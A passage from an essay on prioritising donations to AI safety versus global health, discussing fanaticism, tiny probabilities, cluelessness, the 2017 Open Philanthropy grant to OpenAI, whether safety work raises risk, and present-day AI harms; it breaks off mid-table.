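The walkthrough also includes a donor who is 80 per cent convinced by the sceptical attitude and 20 per cent by the risk-neutral one. GiveWell gets $8 million if the donor splits the money between the attitudes in those proportions. If the donor averages the scores instead, biosecurity gets all $10 million because the largest scores dominate the average, as in the division between moral views.

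The general view behind such results, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. It sounds absurd, but a series of reasonable-looking steps leads to it.

1. Start with saving 100 people for certain.
2. A 99 per cent chance of saving 1,000 seems better.
3. A 98.01 per cent chance of saving 10,000 seems better again.
4. Keep going, each time multiplying the chance by 0.99 and the number of people by ten.

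After 1,375 steps the chance is about one in a million. If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" carries over from each step to the next, then that chance of the final prize is better than saving 100 people for sure. More steps make the chance as small as you like. Risk-weighted utility doesn't block the argument, because with *p*² each step multiplies the weight by about 0.98 and the prize by ten, which is still an improvement. The donor in the earlier example, who turned down a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people, would accept the same chance of saving more than 100 trillion.

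To stop, a donor has to refuse some step. She might prefer a 50 per cent chance of saving a certain number of people to a 49.5 per cent chance of saving any larger number. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call this timidity in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They argue that a theory must either be timid, be reckless and accept the final gamble, or deny that "better than" carries over from step to step, and they find all three options hard to believe.

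Hayden Wilkinson takes the reckless side in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One timid view puts a ceiling on how good the world can be, so that extra lives matter less as the total approaches it. The value of saving someone today then depends on how many good lives there have already been, so a donor might need to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Wilkinson adds that the donor may know she would favour the risky option whatever she learned about Egypt, yet still have to choose the safe one until she learns it.

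These are serious drawbacks, but so is handing over one's savings to anyone who promises a large enough reward. The invented god who demands donations to shrimp is a problem for the reckless donor in particular. No one has found a theory without problems of this kind, which is a reason to avoid letting a ranking depend on the most extreme cases where possible.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A popular compromise is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Rethink Priorities has said it will keep calculating expected values, partly because it thinks they usually agree with this rule, and will also apply risk-averse theories.

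The philosopher Mitchell Barrington objects that the results then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a programme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction counts in full. But if we list the possibilities by the month in which extinction would have happened over the next century, the chance of preventing extinction in any one of the 1,200 months is less than one in a million. The donor then ignores every possibility and values the programme at nothing, even though the facts are the same.

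One reply is to rank outcomes by their value and discount the best ones, as Rethink Priorities' 2026 model does. All 1,200 versions of survival are then close together in the ranking, so describing them more finely makes no difference. But the donor discounts all of them together. With a threshold of 2.5 per cent, a programme with a 1 per cent chance of saving the world gets almost no credit for it, which is hard to defend as ignoring a tiny probability.

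### Is AI safety a tiny probability?

Even a 1 per cent risk from AI, a tenth of Toby Ord's estimate, is far greater than the probability that an invented god exists. But the chance that one donor makes the difference is tiny. At $1 million per microdoom, a gift of $1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction.

Plenty of sensible behaviour has this structure. The chance that a seat belt saves your life on a particular drive is far below one in a million, and the chance that your vote decides a national election is usually smaller still. People who wear seat belts and vote aren't fanatics, because they are thinking about a lifetime of driving, or about what happens if everyone on their side stays at home.

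The toy grant has 44 times the expected value of nets even when only the 8 billion people alive today are counted, so it doesn't need an astronomical payoff either. The charge of fanaticism applies much better to arguments that rely on a small chance of filling the Milky Way.

With a threshold, the value of a grant oddly depends on the size of the donor's budget. A funder that spends $1 billion at the same price removes 1,000 microdooms, a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction. That is above a threshold of 1 in 10,000, while the $1 million grant on its own is below it. The same grant is then worthless from a small donor but valuable as a thousandth of a large donor's budget. The natural fix is for small donors to ask what they achieve together, which amounts to choosing how to group donors instead of how to divide up the possibilities.

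Pooling helps a donor who is averse to making no difference, but perhaps not enough. On the *p*² weighting, one microdoom is worth 0.008 lives. If a thousand donors each buy one and judge the result as a group, the total is worth 8,000 lives, or 8 each. That is a thousand times more than each would get alone, but far fewer than the 182 each could have saved with nets. Assuming constant returns, the group prefers research to nets only if its research removes at least 2.3 percentage points of risk, which would cost about $23 billion. Sempere guesses that the AI safety community has removed 0.01 to 2 points in total so far.

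A milder weighting gives a different answer. Suppose the donors require a 3 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people before they'll give up a certain 10, and r is the matching power of *p* (about *p*^1.31). One microdoom is then worth about 105 lives, and a group needs to buy only six before research beats nets. This calculation leaves out backfires, the reason most of Duffy's projects did badly. She thought a project could also deserve credit as a necessary part of a joint effort that averts a catastrophe, but found that hard to model and left it for later.

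The 1,000 donors with separate gambles could be almost sure of saving thousands of people, because their results would average out. Donors to AI safety all share one outcome. If together they cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points, there is a 98 per cent chance that they make no difference to whether humanity goes extinct, however many donors there are.

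## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and safety work that may do harm

Duffy had to assume the odds that a project would backfire. People still argue in these terms about a real grant. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit whose work was mostly research to advance AI.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted from the grant

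In return for the grant, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained that it thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership.

Open Philanthropy saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI and had the talent to do it. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and for serious work on future policy problems. OpenAI had first asked about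 money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything.

Open Philanthropy published no estimate of how much risk the grant would remove, though it said it would invest a lot for a small chance of a very large impact. To meet Sempere's threshold of $54,000 per microdoom, the $30 million grant had to remove about 560 microdooms. Suppose OpenAI's conduct accounted for one percentage point of existential risk, or 10,000 microdooms (an invented figure). Karnofsky's influence then had to cut that risk by 5.6 per cent. If the money and the endorsement raised the risk by 6 per cent, they would have outweighed that cut, and the grant would have done harm overall. Nobody could measure either effect, and Open Philanthropy did not discuss the second in its published reasons for the grant.

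Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It also said that its view of which labs mattered most came largely from its technical advisers, which gives a sceptic some reason to want an independent opinion.

### Whether the money sped OpenAI up

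Years later, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what the board seat had achieved. Someone involved on the funders' side replied that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. This person wasn't sure what anyone could legally share, and said a board member's counterfactual influence is hard to establish anyway. Another commenter recalled hearing from an Open Philanthropy employee that the seat had led to good changes, which a non-disclosure agreement kept secret.

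The funders' side was more definite about the money. It saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. It thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner or received more from its first backers. It hoped that taking part had even slowed things down a little.

A critic answered that research at the frontier is a matter of luck as well as money, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. The grant pays for 30 extra draws, and how much they matter depends on what else OpenAI could spend:

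| Other money available | Chance of a breakthrough without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $300 million | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| $1 billion | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

OpenAI's first backers had in theory promised up to $1 billion, which would put OpenAI in the last row. The critic accepted that the effect is small if OpenAI had access to much more than $30 million, but doubted that it could count on the rest. The funders' side rejected the comparison because investors also pay for a good story and modest progress. On this evidence, the money probably didn't change much. If so, the case for the grant depends entirely on the board seat, whose results are mostly secret.

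Karnofsky later told Dwarkesh Patel that the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. One of the harsher critics wants outside reviewers to re-examine every major decision in which Karnofsky and Christiano played a part, arguing that people who face no consequences for bad decisions have no stake in getting them right.

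### A stake in Anthropic

Forbes India reports that Dustin Moskovitz also invested his own money in the AI developer Anthropic, in its $124 million funding round in 2021. His wife, Cari Tuna, says this was before it was obvious that AI labs would make money.

In early 2025 the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted any large return to go back into philanthropy, and wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. That figure is out of date, since Anthropic went public a year later at a valuation of $1.5 trillion for the whole company, according to KSL. The couple own no part of OpenAI.

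The move means they can't profit personally, but grants paid from the stake would still depend on an AI company's share price, which was Stan's worry about the new donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and predicts that it will be one of the two main channels for the new money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders.

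None of this shows that any particular grant was biased. Coefficient also pays for work that AI companies may not welcome, including Redwood's investigations and, according to Forbes India, policy advocacy and lobbying.

### How safety work can raise the risk

A grant for safety research can help AI companies even if the money goes elsewhere, because the research can make their products more useful. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Christiano and other safety researchers helped to develop it as a step towards AI that does what people want, and it also helped to turn language models into popular chatbots. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that safety and general capabilities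 are often hard to separate.

However, companies badly want products that follow instructions, so they would probably have paid for similar research before long. If so, the harm comes only from the method arriving months or years earlier. The method also made the models less likely to insult or mislead their users. The worry applies much less to research with little commercial use, such as control evaluations.

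Safety work might also speed up competition. Cappelen and colleagues raise the possibility that if AI looks safe, investors will put in more money and dangerous systems will arrive sooner, but they give no data. Funding a safety-minded company has a more direct effect, because it adds a competitor. Anthropic's early investors helped create a rival to OpenAI, and Tuna herself describes the competitive pressure on AI companies as immense. A supporter could reply that a rival that takes safety seriously gives the others a standard to match. Both effects may be real, and we can't observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

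The third concern is reputation. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if $30 million made little difference to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else in exchange for the seat. He thought this was approval as a safety venture from a funder that safety researchers trusted. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the endorsement very visible.

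The person on the funders' side remembered differently that OpenAI would love to have them but wouldn't mind a refusal. Young organisations also routinely give board seats to large backers. Both points weaken Hoffman's inference about OpenAI's motives, but they don't show whether the endorsement reassured recruits, officials or other donors. A survey of OpenAI's early staff might have shown that.

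Finally, safety programmes train people whom AI companies then hire. Anthropic's recruiters have attended an effective altruism conference, according to Transformer, which at least shows that they want such people. Whether this raises risk depends on what the recruits do. They may make a release safer by testing models for dangerous behaviour, but those who move to product work help the company move faster. Open Philanthropy hoped in 2017 that better careers in industry would draw leading thinkers into safety research. Training programmes' published placement figures usually count a safety job at a company as a success, so they can't be used to determine whether this hiring raises risk.

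### The doomed climber

Cappelen and colleagues have a more general argument, which would apply even if safety research never leaked into products. A climber is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for some chalk. It will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who hands it over turns a few broken bones into a death. The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will at some point fail badly, which they define as directly killing at least 10,000 people.
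2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument concludes that we shouldn't provide safety measures. The paper calls this conclusion surprising and presents the argument as a puzzle in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

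An optimist can reject the first claim and hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people, rules and off-switches. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while destruction requires no precision. Even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, they argue, one bad lapse is enough to cause a catastrophe.

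Another reply is to limit the damage when AI fails. They think the same obstacles apply. They also think a measure that only makes the timing of failure less predictable can do harm. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. With an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15, the expected damage is (25 + 225) ÷ 2, or 125 units, although the average date is the same.

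A third group of replies considers more than the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack will be the bigger one on the town, but we should obviously save it anyway. Perhaps we should likewise prevent small AI disasters even if a large one is coming. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the village's destruction might have led the town to protect itself.

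That reply shows what the dispute is really about. Suppose that without safety measures, an early disaster kills 1 million people and shocks the world into preventing extinction with probability *k*. With the measures, the early disaster never happens, and the measures themselves prevent extinction with probability *s*. If 8 billion lives are at stake, the measures save more people whenever

***s* > *k* − 1/8,000**

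So safety work is worth doing if it is at least as likely to prevent extinction as a disaster would be. If *s* is zero, because safety measures can't prevent the final catastrophe, they do harm when *k* is above 1 in 8,000. But the four premises don't show that *s* is zero, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves think it unwise to be sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligence might ignore us. If safety measures have some chance of working, the conclusion no longer follows from the premises about climbing, and we need estimates of *s* and *k*.

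They suggest that anyone who does accept the argument might favour bans on some AI research, restrictions on hardware, or moving effort away from some kinds of safety work. A donor persuaded by it would therefore rank advocacy for a pause above technical research.

### When nobody knows the sign

A donor could guess at *s*, *k* and the two effects of the OpenAI grant, but Hilary Greaves gives a reason to doubt that a guess is always enough. Every act has countless unforeseen effects. Helping a stranger across the road, for example, changes whom they meet that day and eventually who is born. We have no reason to think these effects favour helping or not helping, so we can treat them as cancelling out.

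In harder cases, we face what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. We have some reason to think that one act's unforeseen effects are systematically better, some reason to think that the other's are, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. The OpenAI grant fits this description because a safety advocate on the board could make a leading developer more careful for years, while the funder's money and approval could bring dangerous AI sooner.

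Philosophers often represent this state with imprecise probabilities. Instead of one probability, a person has the set of all probabilities that fit the evidence. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard rule for comparing options, under which one is at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high on every probability in the set.

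Suppose a grant removes 10 microdooms if it works and adds 10 if it backfires, and the evidence supports any chance of success from 40 to 70 per cent. If *p* is that chance, the expected effect is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

which runs from −2 to +4. On some of the probabilities the grant is better than doing nothing and on others it is worse, so the theory doesn't rank them.

| Option | Expected microdooms removed | Against doing nothing | Against the grant |
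|---|---|---|---|
| The grant | −2 to +4 | Unranked | – |
| The grant plus a certain 1 | −1 to +5 | Unranked | Better |
| A certain 1 | 1 | Better | Unranked |
| A certain 5 | 5 | Better | Better |

The second row shows that the grant and doing nothing aren't tied. If they were, adding a guaranteed microdoom to the grant would make it the better option, but it doesn't. The options therefore can't be ranked in a single list from best to worst, and the usual rule lets a donor choose any option that no other available option beats. Shrinking the estimate towards a prior doesn't avoid the problem, because the donor would first have to choose a single prior.

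### Effects nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni takes the argument much further in a series of posts from 2025, which *Cluelessness* (2026) summarises. We are unaware of many possible consequences of our actions, and can describe others only vaguely. He thinks this differs from ordinary uncertainty. Someone betting on a die can list the six possible results, but a donor to AI safety can't list the possible futures, let alone say how good each would be for everyone in it.

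His argument has three steps:

1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone affected, we need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner with our evidence would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such reason in either direction.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any act is that vague.

So concern for everyone's welfare gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other, or to doing nothing.

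DiGiovanni uses AI safety as his test case because it looks clearly good. Preventing an AI takeover leaves humans in charge of the future, and their values might turn out better or worse than the AI's. Research on controlling AI could speed up development, make companies complacent, or affect an arms race that ends in war. A donor who had never heard of the alignment problem might have paid to speed up superintelligence to reduce other dangers, and we may be missing something just as important.

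Evidence about forecasting supports part of this. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years out. Kruus concludes that we may know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad. He removes the far future from the calculation by treating the two possibilities as symmetrical, and finds that some global health charities then beat work on existential risk. That result also depends on how much risk a dollar removes, since the toy research grant saves a life for $125 even when only living people count. DiGiovanni would reject the symmetry, because he argues that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad is no reason to think they balance exactly.

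His conclusion is narrower than "nothing matters", because a donor can still care about honesty, compassion or their own family. But he uses the third premise against every act, and a claim that broad is hard to establish from examples of past surprises. One critic points out that the line between an understanding good enough to trust and one too vague to use is unclear. DiGiovanni's test is whether the answer changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That sounds reasonable, but people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

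### Setting the unknown effects aside

Most people would say that a donor who can't judge the distant effects should go by the ones they can judge. Kollin and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, turn this into a theory called bracketing. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, compares a charity that grants wishes to sick children with one that provides mosquito nets. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die of malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to another child. Saving lives might also affect population growth, and so the chance that resources run out. The outcome for future generations would be worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they last.

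With the wish charity, the chance of running out is 30 per cent, so the total is 1 + 5, or 6. With the nets, the chance is anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent, so the total runs from 15 down to −60. The standard rule doesn't rank the two. If we set aside future generations, for whom we can't tell which charity is better, the nets are better, by 10 to 1.

In one version of the theory, the donor sets aside each person for whom neither option is clearly better and decides based on everyone else. A donor who follows this version may choose an act that is worse however things turn out. Kollin and colleagues prefer a second version, in which the donor looks for the largest groups of people for whom the options can be compared. Both versions can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, so a donor might pay for a series of swaps and end up with the option they started with. An extended version for sequences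 of choices avoids this.

Bracketing would count against the example grant. Suppose the grant costs $1 million, which would otherwise buy enough nets to save 182 people. The nets are clearly better for those 182. The grant might raise or lower everyone else's chance of survival, so the donor sets them aside and buys nets. Kollin and colleagues likewise conclude that their theory favours near-term causes.

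A reader of the forum post about *Bracketing Cluelessness* complained that bracketing solves the problem by ignoring it. The complaint has some force, because the donor still believes the effects they set aside are probably much larger than the ones they count. The theory explains how to act on the common intuition but gives people who don't already have that intuition little reason to adopt it.

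### Guess, play safe or find out

The simplest alternative is to use a best guess. A donor who takes the middle of the range, 55 per cent, expects the example grant to remove one microdoom and should prefer it to doing nothing. Defenders of this approach say that precise probabilities lead to better decisions in practice, and that our guesses are probably at least a little better than chance. A reply to DiGiovanni compares the donor to a chess player, who can have good reasons for a move, such as protecting the king, without knowing what a grandmaster would see.

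Chess players, however, find out whether they won, and have learned from millions of games that protecting the king helps. Donors to AI safety have no such record of how grants affect the long-term future. They can get feedback on more immediate questions, such as whether a safeguard stops an attack, so the comparison with chess works better for a grant's immediate results than for its long-term effects.

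Adam Elga, whose article one commenter on *Cluelessness* recommends, argues that refusing to choose a number has a drawback too. The following example applies his argument to grants. One grant removes 15 microdooms if advanced AI arrives late and adds 10 if it arrives early. Another does the reverse. If a donor will say only that the chance of an early arrival is between 20 and 80 per cent, the expected reduction from each grant is anywhere from −5 to 10 microdooms, so the donor may turn down both. Yet together the grants remove 5 microdooms whenever advanced AI arrives. The donor will see this when considering both grants at once, but may miss it when judging applications separately as they arrive.

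Another commenter argued that cluelessness can't matter in practice. If it is false, a donor is right to follow their best guess, and if it is true, no other choice is better, so they may as well follow that guess anyway. This argument assumes that donors care only about expected consequences. A donor who also feels a duty to people suffering now, or a duty not to take part in something dangerous, has a reason to act differently once expected consequences no longer favor the best guess.

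Donors can also look for grants that beat doing nothing at every probability in the range. The example grant would do so if its backfire added 5 microdooms instead of 10, because its expected effect would then run from +1 to +5.5. So a grantmaker who can't improve the odds of success might still limit the harm, perhaps by funding only safety research and not general development. DiGiovanni objects that such a grant is robust only against the dangers that have been considered. Even promoting wisdom and cooperation, a favourite broad strategy, has proposed downsides, though one commenter who looked into them doubted that they outweigh the benefits.

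The remaining option is to buy information first. Suppose a study would correctly predict whether the example grant will work four times out of five, and the donor funds the grant only if the prediction is favourable. The expected effect is then

10 × (0.8*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*)) = 10*p* − 2

which runs from +2 to +5. This beats doing nothing, and at every value of *p* it also beats making the grant without the study, by at least one microdoom. A study that is right only three times out of five doesn't settle the matter. Its result runs from 0 to +3, and if *p* is 70 per cent the donor would have done better to make the grant straight away.

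The OpenAI grant was partly a way to buy information. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to improve its understanding of AI research and of which interventions were likely to work, and to make it better able to respond to whatever happened. It planned yearly reviews and a fuller one after three years to assess whether its involvement was helping OpenAI become a positive force for safety. But if the grant also sped OpenAI up or improved its reputation, it caused some of the harm that the information was meant to help prevent. Other donors have also learned little from the grant, because much of what happened on the board is confidential.

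## Present harms and the objection from fairness

A donor who doubts that anyone can estimate a grant's distant effects may prefer to fight harm that AI systems already do. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates such systems, focuses on this kind of harm, and Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. The harms they name include discrimination by algorithms, the conditions of workers who train AI, chatbots that mislead voters, systems that manipulate people's emotions, and data centres' use of energy and water. They also want to correct the imbalance of power between companies, governments and the people AI affects.

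Loi and colleagues think that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable stop asking which AI systems society wants and ask only how to align superintelligence. Expert surveys collect personal judgements, which look like measured probabilities once someone puts them in a formula. The formula then gives more weight to deaths and future lives than to dignity and justice, which are harder to multiply. They argue that this suits AI companies because distant catastrophes don't threaten current profits.

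These critics accept that future people matter, approve of companies testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and are willing to borrow forecasting methods. They also think work on present and future risks could benefit both. But they reject a method in which extinction always overrides everything else.

That complaint is fair against rankings that give future people a large weight, but the toy research grant ranks above mosquito nets even when future people are left out. The point about probabilities also applies to Loi and colleagues, who consider civilisational collapse through rights violations, democratic erosion and failed coordination about as plausible as collapse through misaligned AI. This is also a personal judgement, and they say it needs empirical research. Not all safety donors treat superintelligence as inevitable. Those who fund a campaign for a pause assume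 that people can still choose not to build it, and a pause would cost AI companies a lot of money.

### How present harms drop out

Suppose a $1 million audit stops a government algorithm from wrongly refusing benefits to 20,000 people. The toy research grant costs the same and saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which is 320,000 years of life if each person saved lives another 40 years. To match it, the audit would have to be worth 16 years of life to each person it helps. If future people count in full, the figure rises to more than 1,600 years, which is more than the audit could be worth to anyone within one lifetime.

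Most of the rankings do not make this comparison because they have no entry for such an audit. Microdooms measure only survival, and research years measure only research. Concentrated power counts for more in MacAskill's framework, where it can lower the value of the whole future, but only if it lasts. Discrimination that ends after ten years barely affects that value, however badly it hurts people in the meantime.

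Loi and colleagues would not want to solve this by assigning discrimination a higher number, because on the view of rights they describe, benefits to some people can't make up for violating the basic rights of others. That is a strong reason for a government not to use a discriminatory system, even if the system raises total welfare, but a weaker reason for a donor to pay for the audit, since a donor who funds something else hasn't violated anyone's rights. A donor who chooses accountability work still has to decide between the 20,000 claimants and, say, a town losing its water to a data centre.

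### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives even donors who care only about existential risk a reason to count present harms. It contrasts decisive risk, in which something like a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

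Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers can enter homes through household devices, and surveillance discourages dissent. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Distrust makes order harder to restore, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

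One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the speed at which Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

A ranking depends on how much the earlier damage adds to the danger. Suppose a shock like the blackout has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and causes permanent collapse one time in 1,000 in a healthy society but one time in 100 in a weakened one. Over 30 years, the weakness adds about 5,400 microdooms. A $1 million grant that repaired 1/5,400 of the weakness would be as good as the toy research grant. These numbers are invented, and Kasirzadeh offers none.

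This way of counting would help only some of the causes AlgorithmWatch cares about. Protecting power grids would probably rank far above correcting a biased hiring system, and the harm to people that system rejected would count only to the extent that it contributed to collapse. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give equal attention to how social harms compound. She also proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

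### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

*Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 call by the editors of *Nature* to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The call reflects a worry that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, and how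 much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, and these p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

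| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
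| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one rating fell. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Reading five headlines about extinction evidently doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, though years of news coverage might have a different effect.

But people can worry more about one danger without worrying less about the other, whereas foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time to debate AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

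Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyze each premise of the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A critic who makes this argument has to show that some change occurred, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it took attention away from present harms. Investment in AI did rise, for example, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk. They grant that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current harms.

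It is not known what donations to AI safety would otherwise have paid for. If Coefficient had never taken up AI safety, its money might have gone to mosquito nets and hen welfare, with no increase in funding for algorithmic audits. Researchers could look for displacement in the budgets of foundations that fund work on both AI safety and present harms, or in the time that legislative committees spend on each.

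Some evidence also suggests that the two causes can help each other. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They say that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. A donor who cares only about extinction might therefore have reason to fund a campaign about job losses, if it leads to rules that also restrain dangerous systems. Such a campaign would probably score lower in the ranking of video channels because of its message.

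### Two fields that rarely meet

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and only 609 about both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category.

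The divide is less complete than that figure implies. About half of these authors had keywords from both fields in their work, and the 83 per cent probably includes collaborations among them. People working only on safety had 74 per cent of their collaborations within their own field, and people working only on ethics had 68 per cent.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the two fields as fragile, because 88 per cent of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86 per cent. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, which is common in science. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics author pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

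Separate research communities can study the same problems. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and found a great deal of work on current systems. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. However, their search terms included "robust", which guaranteed many papers of this kind, and they left out the online forums where much discussion of existential risk takes place. Still, a grant for interpretability could give auditors better tools even if the funder didn't have them in mind, and a ranking that counts only risk removed would omit this benefit.

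Part of the disagreement is about facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI and human relationships. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and their disagreement about existential risk isn't the same as the one between AlgorithmWatch and longtermists. Still, evidence could narrow a dispute about forecasts, though people who agreed on every forecast might still disagree about fairness.

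### Comparing one person's claim with another's

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, requires us to be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) explains the theory's appeal with the example of a runaway train. A bystander can stop the train before it kills a man on the track, but stopping it will make all the passengers late. Most people think she must stop it, however many passengers there are. No passenger suffers the sum of all the delays, so nobody's complaint could outweigh the man's.

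Curran applies this to a philanthropist who can either pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die otherwise, or fund AI research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. In expectation it would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment. But each patient would gain a near-certainty of survival, while each citizen would gain a one-in-two-million chance of being saved. Comparing people one at a time therefore favors treating the patients.

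Many critics of adding up people's claims still allow it when the smaller claims are serious enough, so that saving ten people from paralysis can outweigh saving one from death. Curran doubts that tiny risks qualify. A man who sees a child choking across the road must help, even though crossing carries a very small risk of being hit by a car. She argues that if he can't use that risk as a reason to let the child die, then a hundred million people with equally small risks can't use theirs against the patients.

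An AI safety career can be compared with mosquito nets in the same way. The figures below use the career model with 3,000 people in the field, its cost of $6 million per career, and GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life saved. They also assume, for illustration, that protecting one person with a net costs $5.

| | One safety career | Nets for the same $6 million |
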